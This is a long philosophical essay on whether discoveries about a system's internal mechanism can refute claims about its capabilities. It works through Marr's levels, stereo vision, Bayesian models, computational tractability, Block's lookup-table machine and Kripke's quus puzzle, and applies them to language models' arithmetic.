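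### Where the right answer comes from

Rumana thinks the debate over sketches depends on the nature of tasks. She illustrates this with a 1960s experiment by the psychologist Saul Sternberg. Participants memorised a short list of numbers. After a delay, they saw a test number and pulled one of two levers to indicate whether it had been on the list. They took equally long to respond whether it had been there or not.

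Suppose the list has six numbers. People who compare the test number with each entry in turn and stop when they find a match will need 3.5 comparisons on average if the number is on the list, and six if it isn't. People who always go through the whole list need six in both cases. Both procedures give the same answer for every list, so they are two algorithms for one function. Sternberg concluded from response times that participants checked every entry before answering.

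Rumana accepts part of Piccinini and Craver's argument. If scientists want a full explanation of one particular response, everything that made a difference to it is relevant, including the parts of the brain involved. If they ask only why participants weren't faster when the number was on the list, it is enough to say that the participants checked every entry.

She then argues that functional analysis may differ from mechanistic explanation for another reason. Sternberg's list, test number and instructions determined which lever was correct, and on her view they did so regardless of what went on in anyone's head. A functional analysis explains how participants manage to meet this standard. A description of the mechanism alone would not explain that, because it would leave out the standard. But Rumana claims only that if tasks are independent of the mechanisms that perform them, functional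 analysis is distinct from mechanistic explanation. She expects many philosophers to reject that condition and define a task by what a mechanism does or what it evolved to do.

For addition, the condition is easy to accept. The right answer to 36 + 59 is 95 because of arithmetic and the conventions for writing numbers, and nothing researchers find in a network could change that. This seems to be the soundest part of the idea behind the immunity thesis. But a capability claim also implies that a system meets the standard for a right answer. On Rumana's account, the task situation determines which response is correct, while the response a participant actually gives depends causally on the mechanism. Success requires the two responses to match, so anyone who studies the mechanism is studying what produces one of them.

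She also points out that a run of correct responses could in principle be a coincidence. Sternberg's participants made so few errors that he inferred the connection between what they remembered and what he had shown them was not accidental. When we say that someone can do a task, we normally assume such a connection, and it lies partly inside the person.

### From algorithm to output

All these defences of autonomy support the view that a true higher-level description can explain something without lower-level detail. Whether the description is true of a given system is a separate question, and lower-level detail can sometimes settle it.

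Even in the examples that philosophers use to support autonomy, lower-level findings can refute higher-level claims. Putnam's geometrical explanation applies only to rigid pegs, so a chemist who discovers that the peg is soft putty has shown that one could push it through the round hole. Monetary exchanges have no physical nature in common, yet a bank clerk can use ultraviolet light to discover that a note is forged.

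Woodward's condition helps locate the gap. Suppose the higher-level variables are the two numbers a shop assistant enters, 9,999 and 1. With both fixed, the result still depends on the inside of the register. Four number wheels, as in the engineer's register, give 0000, while five would give 10000. The number of wheels becomes irrelevant only if we also hold fixed that the register adds numbers of this size. The defender can't assume that it does, because this is what someone who doubts the capability claim wants to find out.

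The argument for immunity has the same gap between steps 2 and 4. Many algorithms can compute the same function, but it doesn't follow that one algorithm can compute many functions. Similarly, you can't work out someone's address from their town, because a town has many addresses. But you can work out the town from the full address, so an address in Leeds refutes the claim that the person lives in York.

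For algorithms, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The system runs algorithm A.
2. For some pair of numbers within the range of the claim, A gives something other than the sum.
3. So the system gives a wrong total for that pair, and it doesn't compute addition over that range.

Line 1 comes from a mechanistic finding, and line 2 is a mathematical claim. If both are true, the capability claim is false, even if nobody has ever given the system that pair.

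The inference holds only under several conditions. Researchers have to know how the system encodes numbers, because the same changes in a machine could represent different calculations under another code. If the algorithm involves chance, it fixes only the probability of each output. The system must also run the algorithm as described. A network might have a second mechanism that takes over for the inputs where the first one fails, and researchers who had found only the first would draw the wrong conclusion. These conditions limit how often mechanistic findings refute capability claims in practice, but the immunity thesis requires that no such finding ever could.

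The argument goes wrong at step 3, because "concern" has two meanings. A mechanistic finding concerns the algorithm or its parts in the sense that it is about them, but it can still have consequences for something else. The engineer who counted the wheels in the register learned a fact about wheels, and it followed that some totals would be wrong. Povich notes that Marr's levels arguably aren't related as causes to effects or as parts to wholes, and that they are best understood as levels of description. If they describe the same system, the descriptions at different levels have to be consistent with each other.

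A defender could reply that the wrong total refutes the claim, and that the wheels only allow the engineer to predict it. This is partly right, because if "add" names only a function, a finding about mechanism can count against the claim only through its consequences for outputs. But the engineer has not seen the wrong total. Her evidence that the register can't add 9,999 and 1 is the wheels and some arithmetic. To insist that only an observed output could refute the claim, the defender would have to restrict it to sums that someone has already tried, and the claim would then no longer be about what the register can do.

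A narrower thesis still holds: if a capability claim is only about a function, a mechanistic finding cannot refute it when that finding is compatible with correct outputs throughout the claim's range. An unfamiliar procedure, such as the idealised version of Haiku's method, is therefore not in itself an objection to such a claim. But if researchers proved that Haiku's actual rough estimate goes wrong for even one pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and that nothing later in the network corrects it, they would refute the claim that Haiku adds over that whole range.

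## When findings about process changed claims about function in cognitive science

Psychologists and biologists have often had to decide whether a discovery about how something works should change their account of what it does. In Marr's research on stereo vision, the account of what the brain computes outlasted the first algorithm he proposed for it, as a defender of the immunity thesis would expect. In other cases, findings about mechanism changed the account of function.

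### Two images of the same dots

The two eyes view a scene from slightly different positions, so an object's image falls in a slightly different place in each eye. The brain uses this difference, called disparity, to estimate depth. To measure disparity, the brain has to work out which points in the two images come from the same spot in the scene, which is difficult when many points look alike. Four identical dots in each image can form 16 pairs, of which only four are correct.

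In 1960 Bela Julesz found that people can solve this problem for random-dot stereograms, which are pairs of images that each look like a random field of dots. When each eye sees a different image, shapes appear at different depths. Neither image contains a recognisable object, so viewers must rely on the dots alone.

Marr and Poggio's computational theory of matching assumes that a dot matches at most one dot in the other image and that disparity varies smoothly almost everywhere. A rough count shows why these assumptions usually pick out the right matches. Suppose one position in ten holds a dot. On a flat surface with 1,000 positions, the correct disparity lines up all 100 dots with their partners. At a wrong disparity, each dot has about a one-in-ten chance of lining up with another dot, which gives only about 10 matches.

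Marr and Poggio (1976), in *Cooperative Computation of Stereo Disparity*, turned the two conditions into a network with one cell for every possible match. A cell is either on (1) or off (0), and at the start every cell whose two dots could match is on, including the false matches. All the cells then update repeatedly by the rule

new state = σ(S − εR + C₀)

S is the number of active neighbours with the same disparity. R is the number of active rivals, the cells that pair one of the same two dots with a different dot, and ε sets how much each rival counts. C₀ is the cell's starting state, and σ gives 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. With ε at 2 and a threshold of 3, a cell with five neighbours and one rival gets 5 − 2 + 1 = 4 and stays on. A cell with two neighbours and three rivals gets 2 − 6 + 1 = −3 and switches off. After enough rounds, the network settles on a consistent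 set of matches, and it solved random-dot stereograms.

Three years later, Marr and Poggio (1979), in *A computational theory of human stereo vision*, listed findings that algorithms of this kind failed to explain. The network can in principle interpret a stereogram without eye movements, but these seem to be important for human stereo vision. People can combine two images even when one is badly out of focus, which suggests that the brain matches coarse and fine detail separately. Some people can tolerate one image being 15% larger than the other. People can combine only a small range of disparities, about 0.1 to 0.3 degrees, and Marr and Poggio thought it surprising that the brain would need such an elaborate way of eliminating false matches over that range. The network also needs many cells tuned to different disparities, whereas work by Whitman Richards suggested that people have two broad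 pools of detectors, one for points nearer than where the eyes are aimed and one for points further away.

Their new algorithm filters both images at several degrees of coarseness and matches the zero-crossings. Coarse filters produce few zero-crossings, so there are few false matches. Marr and Poggio estimated that if the search extends no more than half the filter's width to either side, it will find a second candidate less than 5% of the time. The coarse matches then guide eye movements that bring the images into closer alignment, so that the finer filters can match them within their smaller range. A memory stores the depths found so far.

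The case supports a version of the immunity thesis, because the evidence concerned how people match images, and nobody had reason to doubt that they do. But the two algorithms don't always produce the same output. If the eyes stay still and the disparity is too large for the coarsest filter, the second algorithm fails on a dense pattern of dots that the first can solve. So all that survived was a pair of conditions on good matches, which allow algorithms to differ in some of their outputs.

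Even those conditions are open to revision. If two marks line up for one eye but appear separate to the other, one item in the first image has to match two in the second. Marr allowed for such cases by requiring uniqueness "almost always". *The Uniqueness Constraint Revisited* treats the strictness of any matching constraint as a balance between effectiveness and flexibility that may differ between species and situations. Experiments showing that people routinely match one dot with several would have counted against the computational theory itself.

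### Behaving as if one followed Bayes' rule

The argument over Bayesian models of cognition concerns claims about function that are harder to define precisely. These models treat perception and reasoning as inference under uncertainty. A modeller specifies how probable each hypothesis is before the evidence is seen (the prior), how probable the evidence would be under each hypothesis (the likelihood), and how good or bad each outcome would be (the utility function). The modeller then derives how an ideal reasoner would respond. Love (2015) observes in *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain* that researchers now routinely take Marr's top level to mean the optimal input-output function under some set of assumptions.

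Few people consciously calculate probabilities when they recognise a word. Defenders of the model usually say that people behave as if they had computed the ideal solution, however they really reach it. On this view, brain scans or response times that reveal some other process don't contradict the model. The psychologist John Anderson took a similar position in 1991, in a passage that Love quotes: "All mechanistic proposals which implement the same rational prescription are the same." This is close to the immunity thesis, applied to people.

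Critics complain that the models are protected from behavioural evidence too. Suppose an experimenter flashes a word so briefly that it could be "house" or "horse", and what the participant sees favours "horse" by 2 to 1. If "house" is three times as common in ordinary reading, the combined odds are 3 to 2 for "house", so an ideal reasoner would choose "house". If participants say "horse" instead, the modeller can suppose that they expect both words equally often in an experiment, or that they consider it worse to miss "horse" than to miss "house". Either assumption can make "horse" the ideal answer.

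In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), Bowers and Davis argue that modellers can alter priors, likelihoods and utility functions in so many arbitrary ways that Bayesian models become unfalsifiable. They add that Bayesian theories rarely predict data better than the alternatives. They also argue that many of the important constraints on psychological theories come from biology, evolution and the way the mind processes information, and that a modeller who ignores these constraints can explain almost any behaviour as optimal.

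Matt Jones and Bradley Love had made a related criticism in 2011. As Love later summarized it, modellers who look only at the environment discard evidence from physiology, brain imaging, response times and child development. They also tend to ignore how much time and energy a mechanism needs, even though these affect natural selection, which can only modify existing organisms. *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* also criticizes researchers for being selective about which tasks they report and which models they fit to them.

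In *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) reply that Bowers and Davis misdescribe why researchers build Bayesian models and how they use them. They also object that the critics never test the approach against specific alternatives. The Bayesian models offer teleological explanations, which account for a behaviour by showing that it is a good solution to a problem. Bowers and Davis (2012) answer that such an explanation must assume that people are close to optimal, and that in practice researchers treat a model's success as evidence for both the explanation and the optimality.

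The critics are right that a Bayesian model is hard to refute when modellers can adjust its assumptions freely, but modellers can fix those assumptions in advance. They can count how often "house" and "horse" occur in ordinary text, set the pay-offs, and accept the prediction that follows. The model can then fail, and its claim about function becomes exact enough for findings about process to bear on it.

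One such finding would be that people consider only a sample of the possible answers. Suppose the evidence makes one word 70% probable, and all mistakes are equally bad. An ideal reasoner always chooses that word. Someone who draws one candidate at random, weighted by probability, chooses it 70% of the time, and someone who draws three and follows the majority chooses it about 78% of the time. If people sample this way, they don't behave as if they computed the ideal response, although they get closer to it as they draw more samples.

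Many Bayesian researchers accept this and use the ideal solution as a starting point. Love describes a model of how people sort things into categories that considers a sample of the possible groupings and fits people's behaviour better than the full ideal solution does. But he doubts that limited capacity explains every departure from the ideal. In some learning and decision tasks, extra capacity or sophistication makes performance worse, and in others people differ because of their style of thinking. So researchers can't assume that people would reach the ideal solution with more memory or time.

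### Too many combinations to check

The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues have argued more generally that if a function would take too long to compute, no mind computes it, however well it seems to describe what people do.

*Theory Before the Test* (van Rooij and Baggio, 2021) illustrates Marr's top level with a function for revising beliefs. The function takes some new information and a network of beliefs that support or conflict with each other. It returns a revised set of beliefs that incorporates the information and is as coherent as possible.

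Suppose someone believes that a café is open and that its lights are on, and then learns that the owner is on holiday. The first two beliefs support each other, while "open" conflicts with "on holiday". One simple measure of coherence counts the links that a set of beliefs satisfies. A supporting link counts if the person accepts both beliefs or rejects both, and a conflicting link counts if the person accepts exactly one. With the news about the owner accepted, four combinations remain:

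| Café open | Lights on | Links satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1 |
| yes | no | 0 |
| no | yes | 1 |
| no | no | 2 |

The most coherent response is to give up both of the old beliefs.

Four combinations are easy to check, but each additional belief doubles the number. Thirty undecided beliefs have about a billion combinations, sixty have about 10¹⁸, and a hundred have about 10³⁰. At a billion combinations per second, a mind would need about one second to check every combination of thirty beliefs, 37 years for sixty, and roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe for a hundred.

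A psychologist might reply that people use a heuristic, a quick method that usually works well. For example, they might change one belief at a time and stop when no single change makes their beliefs as a whole more coherent. In the café example, rejecting only "open" leaves the score at 1, and rejecting only "lights on" reduces it to 0. The person therefore stops at once and goes on believing that the café is open. The heuristic gives a different output from the original function, so it computes a different function. Any quick heuristic must do so if the original function is infeasible, because a heuristic that always gave the same output would be a quick way of computing the original function.

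Showing that a function is infeasible takes more than finding a slow procedure for it. Van Rooij and Baggio quote an example of two systems that multiply, one by the school method and the other by repeated addition. The second takes twice as long to work out 24 × N as 12 × N. With a ten-digit multiplier it would need billions of additions, but the school method would need only ten partial products, so multiplication is still feasible. For the coherence function, the evidence of infeasibility is that finding the highest score in any such network is NP-hard. A fast, exact method for all cases would also yield fast, exact methods for thousands of other problems that have no known ones. Most computer scientists think that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

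If they are right, the multiple realizability of functions does not help defend the claim, because the tractability argument rules out every algorithm that computes the function. The argument can therefore refute the claim before anyone knows which procedure people follow. It relies only on general facts about the lower levels, such as how many steps a brain can carry out in the time available.

One objection is that people only approximate the function. This may be true, but it replaces the original claim with a weaker one, and anyone making the weaker claim has to say what counts as close. In the café example, the heuristic satisfies one link out of a possible two, but it accepts both of the beliefs that the best solution rejects. For some problems, even guaranteeing an answer close to the best is NP-hard.

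A better objection is that people may rarely meet the difficult cases. If a hundred beliefs fall into ten unconnected groups of ten, a mind can treat each group separately and check only 10 × 1,024 = 10,240 combinations, which is feasible. A psychologist can therefore claim that people compute the coherence function for networks of this kind. The tractability argument doesn't count against that claim, but evidence that people's beliefs are much more interconnected would.

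### Genes, enzymes and body heat

The philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson use the phrase "reconstituting the phenomenon" for cases where research on a mechanism changes scientists' account of what they were trying to explain. One of their examples, which Shagrir and Bechtel repeat, is the work of the geneticists George Beadle and Edward Tatum. Researchers in biochemical genetics had set out to explain how genes produce an organism's visible traits. In 1941 Beadle and Tatum reported exposing a bread mould to X-rays and looking for strains that could no longer make a substance they needed, such as a vitamin. Breeding experiments indicated that a change in a single gene could cause such a defect. Beadle and Tatum came to describe genes as involved in making enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in cells.

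A gene can contribute to an enzyme, the enzyme to a reaction and the reaction to a trait, so it was still true of the whole chain that genes affect traits. The account of the gene's own part in the chain changed. Biologists have since revised the new account too, because many genes specify proteins that are not enzymes.

Shagrir and Bechtel also mention the study of animal heat. Researchers spent about a hundred years trying to explain how animals produce heat, and around 1930 they recognised that animals can't use it as a source of energy for work. That energy is stored in a molecule called ATP, and much research then turned to how cells make ATP. The measurements of heat were still correct, but the discovery changed ideas about what the process was for, which in Marr's terms belongs to the "why" half of the top level.

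Anatomy has prompted a similar change in vision research. The cortex has at least as many connections running back to earlier stages of processing as running forward, and probably many more. Marr doubted that expectations shape early vision much, since we often see things we don't expect. Shagrir and Bechtel reported in 2014 that some researchers had nevertheless begun to describe vision as a process in which the brain predicts its input and processes further only what it failed to predict. The backward connections made this proposal more plausible, but they don't prove it, because they could serve other purposes.

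These examples suggest that discoveries about mechanism can give scientists reason to revise claims about function, but only some of them involve refutation. In the gene and heat cases, scientists replaced an account of a process's role, whereas "can add" may not ascribe a role at all. The sampling and coherence cases are closer to a capability claim because the claims in them specify an output for every input in some range.

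Marr and Poggio's theory survived because its two conditions did not specify how large a disparity people can handle or whether they need to move their eyes. The new evidence could therefore count against the first algorithm without counting against the theory. If Marr and Poggio had claimed that people can match images at any disparity while keeping their eyes still, the narrow range that experimenters measured would have refuted that claim.

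## Whether capability terms say only which function is computed

The argument that findings about mechanism can't refute capability claims assumes that a capability term such as "add" specifies only which function a system computes. If the term also implied something about how the system gets its answers, a finding about mechanism could refute the claim even if every answer were right. Some capability terms, but not all, do imply something about how a system gets its answers.

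### Succeeding when it tries

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin propose that, roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed were it to "try". This amends a simpler definition, which they think most AI researchers use. On that definition, a model can add if there are some conditions, such as a suitable wording of the question, in which it reliably gives correct sums. But a model may succeed by coincidence. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but it is no evidence that the model can add.

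Under the amended definition, therefore, a model can add if there are background conditions in which it reliably gives the correct sum across addition problems when it tries to add. "Trying" means only that the best explanation of the model's output is that it was directed at adding, so a model can try without having a will or intentions.

Harding and Sharadin also offer a test for whether a model is trying. If it is trying to add, its answer should change when the user changes 23 to 24, and stay the same when the user asks for "the sum of 23 and 34" instead. The model told to answer 57 fails the first part. An evaluator discards the outputs that fail the test and scores the rest. For example, if a model ignores 100 of 1,000 questions and gets 891 of the other 900 right, it scores 99% rather than 89%. The result becomes less reliable as the evaluator discards more outputs.

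The definition doesn't mention any algorithm, so the column method, Haiku's two paths and the 10-parameter network from the addition contest could all satisfy it, and so could memorisation. Harding and Sharadin use the example of a man called Kevin, who separates Ming vases from forgeries. If he has only memorised the labels of the vases in the test, his score is no evidence that he can judge other vases. But if he has memorised every Ming vase there is, they think it fair to say that he can detect forgeries. By the same reasoning, a model that had memorised all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 could add over that range.

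Harding and Sharadin come close to accepting the premise, but they don't accept it for every capability. Their test measures only behaviour, so it can't separate two capabilities that would produce the same behaviour in all conditions. They suggest that understanding language and being sensitive to which words occur together may be two such capabilities. They also say that researchers may have to look inside a model to find the best explanation of its output, and that evaluators could make an internal state part of what counts as success. On their account, the relevance of mechanism depends partly on the standard of success for the task. For adding two-digit numbers, their standard is that the output equals x + y.

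### A machine that only looks things up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued against the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. The view derives from Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

Block pointed out that people can type only a limited number of sentences in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. He imagined a large team of programmers who record every conversation in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what his Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the judge's next remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with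 the three sentences so far and prints the fourth sentence of one of them.

Nobody could build Block's machine, because there are too many possible conversations. Block started from an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word sentences and supposed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. At about a hundred sentences an hour, that gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answered that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a view about what intelligence is.

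The machine would reply sensibly to anything the judge typed, yet Block said that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers had thought of all its clever remarks in advance. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he called psychologism. If he is right, the premise fails for "is intelligent". An engineer who opened the machine and found only a tape and a search mechanism would refute the claim that it is intelligent, even though it would never give a silly reply during the hour-long test.

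Block argues that the ordinary concept of intelligence already takes account of method, in reply to the objection that he has given "intelligent" a new meaning. His example is a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. Once we know the man's method, we no longer take his brilliant moves as evidence of intelligence.

The machine's time limit is a more serious worry. Block grants that people could probably keep talking sensibly forever if they had unlimited memory and nothing distracted them, whereas his machine could not. But anyone who defines intelligence by what people could do under those conditions has to distinguish language mechanisms from memory and motivation. That brings claims about internal processes into the definition, which is what Block wanted to show.

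None of this shows that a lookup table can't add. Block accepted that his machine has the capacity to reply sensibly, but argued that intelligence requires something more. A table of sums, together with a device that finds the right entry, also has the capacity to give correct totals. To extend Block's argument to addition, one would have to show that adding requires more than this capacity. The table's lack of intelligence doesn't show that, because cash registers can add and they aren't intelligent either.

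A table of sums for pairs of numbers from 0 to 9,999,999,999 would need 10²⁰ entries, and no table could cover all the whole numbers unless it were infinite. Any finite table therefore gives no answer to some sums, which is a failure in its outputs. If the claim is only that the device adds the numbers its table covers, Block's example gives no reason to deny it.

Block also considers a two-way radio with an intelligent person at the other end. The radio produces sensible replies, but Block denies that the radio itself has the capacity to make them. Similarly, if a language model passes every sum to a calculator program, the model and the program together can add, but their correct answers don't establish that the model could add on its own.

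### Rules and information

The premise is also ambiguous, because "function" can mean a set of input-output pairs or a rule that determines the set. The rules n² − 1 and (n + 1)(n − 1) determine the same set. For n = 7, the first gives 49 − 1 and the second gives 8 × 6, and both equal 48. If a capability term names a set, a system can have the capability by following either rule. If the term names a rule and implies that the system's procedure has the same structure, the claim that a system has the capability could be false even if all its outputs are correct.

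The blog post *Linguistics from a Marrian perspective 2* (2016) discusses a case where researchers cared which of two rules gives the meaning of "most". Under the first rule, "most of the dots are yellow" is true if there are more yellow dots than dots of other colours. Under the second, it is true if the number of yellow dots is greater than the total number of dots minus the number of yellow dots. With ten dots, six of them yellow, the first rule compares 6 with 4 and the second compares 6 with 10 − 6. The rules agree for every finite collection, but Paul Pietroski and his colleagues argued for the second as an account of what "most" means, using evidence about how people compare quantities in visual tasks.

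Their argument assumes that the rule in a computational-level description has much the same structure as the procedure people use. The blog post recommends keeping this as a working assumption until evidence goes clearly against it. Anyone who accepts it can use findings about process to reject a computational-level claim without finding any difference in outputs.

But a rule can specify a function without describing a procedure. Two equations define addition on the whole numbers:

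a + 0 = a

a + (b + 1) = (a + b) + 1

The rules of arithmetic determine that 36 + 59 is 95, but they don't imply that anyone who adds 36 and 59 counts up in 59 steps. In a comment on the post, a reader makes the same point about logic, whose rules determine which proofs are valid but not how people find them. When people say that a network adds, they normally use the rules of arithmetic to specify the right answers, so the function in the premise is best understood, for "add", as a set of input-output pairs.

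Other terms may require more than the right input-output pairs without specifying every step of an algorithm. Peacocke (1986), in *Explanation in Computational Psychology*, used the name "level 1.5" for descriptions of which information an algorithm draws on. For sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, the column method draws on a hundred one-digit sums and the fact that each place is worth ten times the place to its right. A method that adds the tens first and corrects them afterwards is a different algorithm but draws on the same information. A table of all 10,000 totals draws on a separate fact for each sum.

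The two methods would fail differently if damaged. If the column method's stored answer for 6 + 9 changed from 15 to 14, it would get every sum with a 6 above a 9 in either column wrong, which is 199 of the 10,000. Changing one total in the large table would affect only one sum. Haiku seems to reuse facts as the column method does, since the component for 6 + 9 that Lindsey and colleagues replaced also helped it work out the date of a journal article.

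The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn set a stricter standard. He called two systems strongly equivalent only if they produce the same outputs by running the same algorithm. The two ways of searching a memorised list in Sternberg's experiment are not strongly equivalent. A psychologist needs strong equivalence to model how people search their memory, though a shopkeeper who wants a machine that adds can use one that runs any correct algorithm.

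### Unfamiliar ways of adding

People may still be reluctant to say that Haiku adds, because its method is so unlike the one they learned at school. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, regard this sort of reluctance as a bias they call mechanistic chauvinism, the tendency to treat any substantive difference from human strategy as evidence that a model's solution lacks generality, even when the model does as well as people or better. Their example is a language model that has learned a general algorithm for addition different from the human one. They hold that this difference alone is no reason to deny that the model is competent at addition, and that what matters is whether the algorithm is robust and general.

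They also warn against defining a competence by its physical implementation. If the definition of adding mentioned neurons, it would follow without any experiment that silicon computers can't add. They want questions about what models can do to remain open to evidence.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that chauvinism can also mean holding models to a standard that people don't meet. Requiring the column method for addition would be such a standard. Many people work out 36 + 59 by adding 60 and taking away 1, and we still say that they can add.

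Block made a similar point about intelligence by imagining Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose minds work very differently from ours. He thought it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. Psychologism avoids this chauvinism because it rules out at least one kind of process, such as searching a giant list of conversations, without requiring all intelligent beings to use the same kind.

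But Millière and Rathkopf don't think just any method will do. They say that a model with a giant table of memorised sums would not be competent at addition, because it couldn't apply what it had memorised to new cases. If the new cases are sums missing from the table, the model would get them wrong, and a defender of the premise could agree that it isn't competent. But Millière and Rathkopf also say that competence should depend on the generality and flexibility of a system's computations. If they mean that even a complete table for a limited range isn't enough, they are making method part of competence and disagreeing with what Harding and Sharadin say about Kevin.

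The disagreement matters little for large ranges, since a network with ten parameters cannot store 10²⁰ memorised sums. Large language models can store far more, but their capacity to memorise is also limited, as Millière and Buckner (2026) note in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. These models reproduce some of their training text word for word, but they also produce text that wasn't in it, so they are not literally machines of Block's kind.

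### How much procedure a term includes

Everyday verbs also differ in how much they imply about the causes of behaviour. In a later chapter, Block observes that movements that would be throwing with one mental cause might be a dance to get rid of ants with another. Calling a movement a throw therefore implies something about its cause. The table applies the same question to five capability terms.

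| Term | What it requires | Could a finding about method refute the claim if every output were acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| adds | the correct total for every pair in the range | no |
| sorts | the same items in the right order | no |
| translates | a text with the same meaning in another language | no, unless the speaker also means that the translator understands it |
| does long division by the school method | the correct quotient, reached by that algorithm | yes |
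| reasons | a suitable kind of process | yes |

Insertion sort takes the items one at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted. For 1,000 names it may need 499,500 comparisons. Merge sort combines short sorted lists into longer ones and needs at most about 9,000. Both sort the names, so "sorts" doesn't specify a procedure. It doesn't quite specify a function either, because if two people on the list have the same name, either order is acceptable. The premise should therefore be amended slightly to say that capability terms specify only which outputs are acceptable.

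Translation needs the same amendment, since a sentence usually has several good translations, and it is also harder to state what makes one acceptable. People usually judge whether software translates by the text it produces, but when they say that a person translates, they may also assume that she understands both languages. Block's example of someone who memorises replies in Chinese but understands only English shows that a person could give good replies without such understanding. A speaker who means "translates" to include understanding is making a claim about process.

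The claim that a machine "does long division by the school method" requires something close to strong equivalence. To divide 7,416 by 24, the school method first finds that 24 goes into 74 three times, with 2 left over. Bringing down the 1 gives 21, which is too small, so the next digit is 0. Bringing down the 6 gives 216, which is nine times 24, so the answer is 309. A machine could instead subtract 24 repeatedly and count 309 subtractions. Discovering this would refute the claim, even though the machine's answer was correct. Denying the claim would not be chauvinism, because the claim specified the method.

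A model that writes out the steps of long division may or may not use them to get its answer. Haiku described carrying the 1 when its internal processes did something else. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the validity of the steps a model writes can be surprisingly unrelated to whether its final answer is right. To support the claim that a model uses the steps it writes, researchers would have to check that each step contributes to the next.

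Philosophers disagree about how much "reasons" requires, and Millière and Buckner describe accounts that range from very demanding to fairly permissive. Paul Boghossian holds that a person who draws an inference must take the premises to support the conclusion. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum describe a less demanding kind of inference, which can happen without awareness but must apply a logical rule to representations with a language-like structure. Buckner's own account is more permissive still, and allows an animal to reason by judging similarities, without language-like representations or formal logic. But even on this account, merely activating memorised pairs of inputs and outputs is not reasoning, so Block's machine does not reason.

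Nicholas Shea distinguishes two kinds of computation that researchers could look for. The first relies on particular words, as when a system has learned to continue "Curiosity killed the" with "cat". The second works whatever the content, as when a system infers B from "if A then B" and A. In an experiment described by Millière and Buckner, Wu and colleagues trained a transformer to follow chains of assignments in simple programs, such as x = 5, y = x, z = y. By changing the transformer's internal states, they found a mechanism that tracked the chain regardless of the variables and values involved, which is evidence of the second kind of computation. Whether that kind is enough for reasoning depends on the account of reasoning, and a network trained only on such programs may differ from a large language model.

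The premise therefore holds for "adds" in its ordinary use. With the amendment about acceptable outputs, it also holds for "sorts", and for "translates" when only the resulting text matters. It fails for "reasons" and for any other term that specifies a method. If a model gets a perfect score on an addition test, we need only know that it would also get the untested sums right to conclude that it adds. A perfect score on a reasoning test doesn't show that a model reasons without evidence about its process.

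## Which function a finite record of behaviour supports

Nobody can test a network on every sum. If it has answered 10,000 addition problems correctly, its answers fit addition and also many other functions that differ from addition only on untested problems. The philosopher Saul Kripke based a well-known puzzle on this fact in his 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*.

### Plus and quus

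Kripke imagines someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that the answer should be 5, because by "plus" she has always meant quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

All her earlier answers fit quus as well as they fit addition. A longer record wouldn't help, because the sceptic could replace 57 with a number larger than any she has added. Every finite record of correct sums therefore fits addition and infinitely many functions like quus.

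The sceptic accepts that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that he is asking what fact about the speaker makes it true that she meant addition. It certainly seems there must be one. The lecture slides *Kripkenstein* describe a customer who buys textbooks for $68 and $57 and concludes that she owes $5. We would say she is wrong, but she would be right if her "+" meant quus.

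Someone testing a network has the less puzzling question of what it will output for sums it hasn't yet received. Tanswell and Berg, in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, use quus to raise this question without assuming that a language model means anything or follows rules. Any finite set of training examples is compatible with any output in a new case. They point out that the model could even get wrong a sum it has got right before, for example by giving 2 + 2 = 4 everywhere except on line 1,389 of a proof.

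The same seems to be true of people. Tanswell and Berg reply that people have similar biology and culture, and that long experience shows they rarely extend a pattern differently from one another. They think we lack that assurance about language models. If they are right, we trust a colleague's next sum partly because her brain is like ours, which is evidence about what produces her answers.

A record can also determine a function if we already know something general about the function. Lewis, Ghani and colleagues (2025) prove this for some functions on lists in *Filter Equivariant Functions*. Suppose that a function turns [2, 3] into [3, 2], that it ignores what the items are, and that removing items before applying it gives the same result as removing them afterwards. Removing the 4 from [2, 4, 3] leaves [2, 3], so 3 must come before 2 in the output for [2, 4, 3]. The same reasoning for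 the other two pairs puts 4 before 2 and 3 before 4, so the output is [3, 4, 2]. The single example determines the output for every list in this way, and the function is reversal.

Addition has a similar property, since raising either number by 1 always raises the total by 1. Quus lacks it, because 56 quus 56 is 112 but 56 quus 57 is 5. But a finite record can't establish that a system has such a property for all inputs. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that a sceptic could ask the same question about their own conditions.

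### What the system would answer

One reply to Kripke's sceptic is that there are facts about what a person would say as well as what she has said. Philosophers call these facts dispositions. A glass, for example, is fragile if it would shatter when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. On the dispositional view, someone means addition by "plus" if she would give the sum when asked. If she would have answered 125 to 68 + 57 all along, she didn't mean quus.

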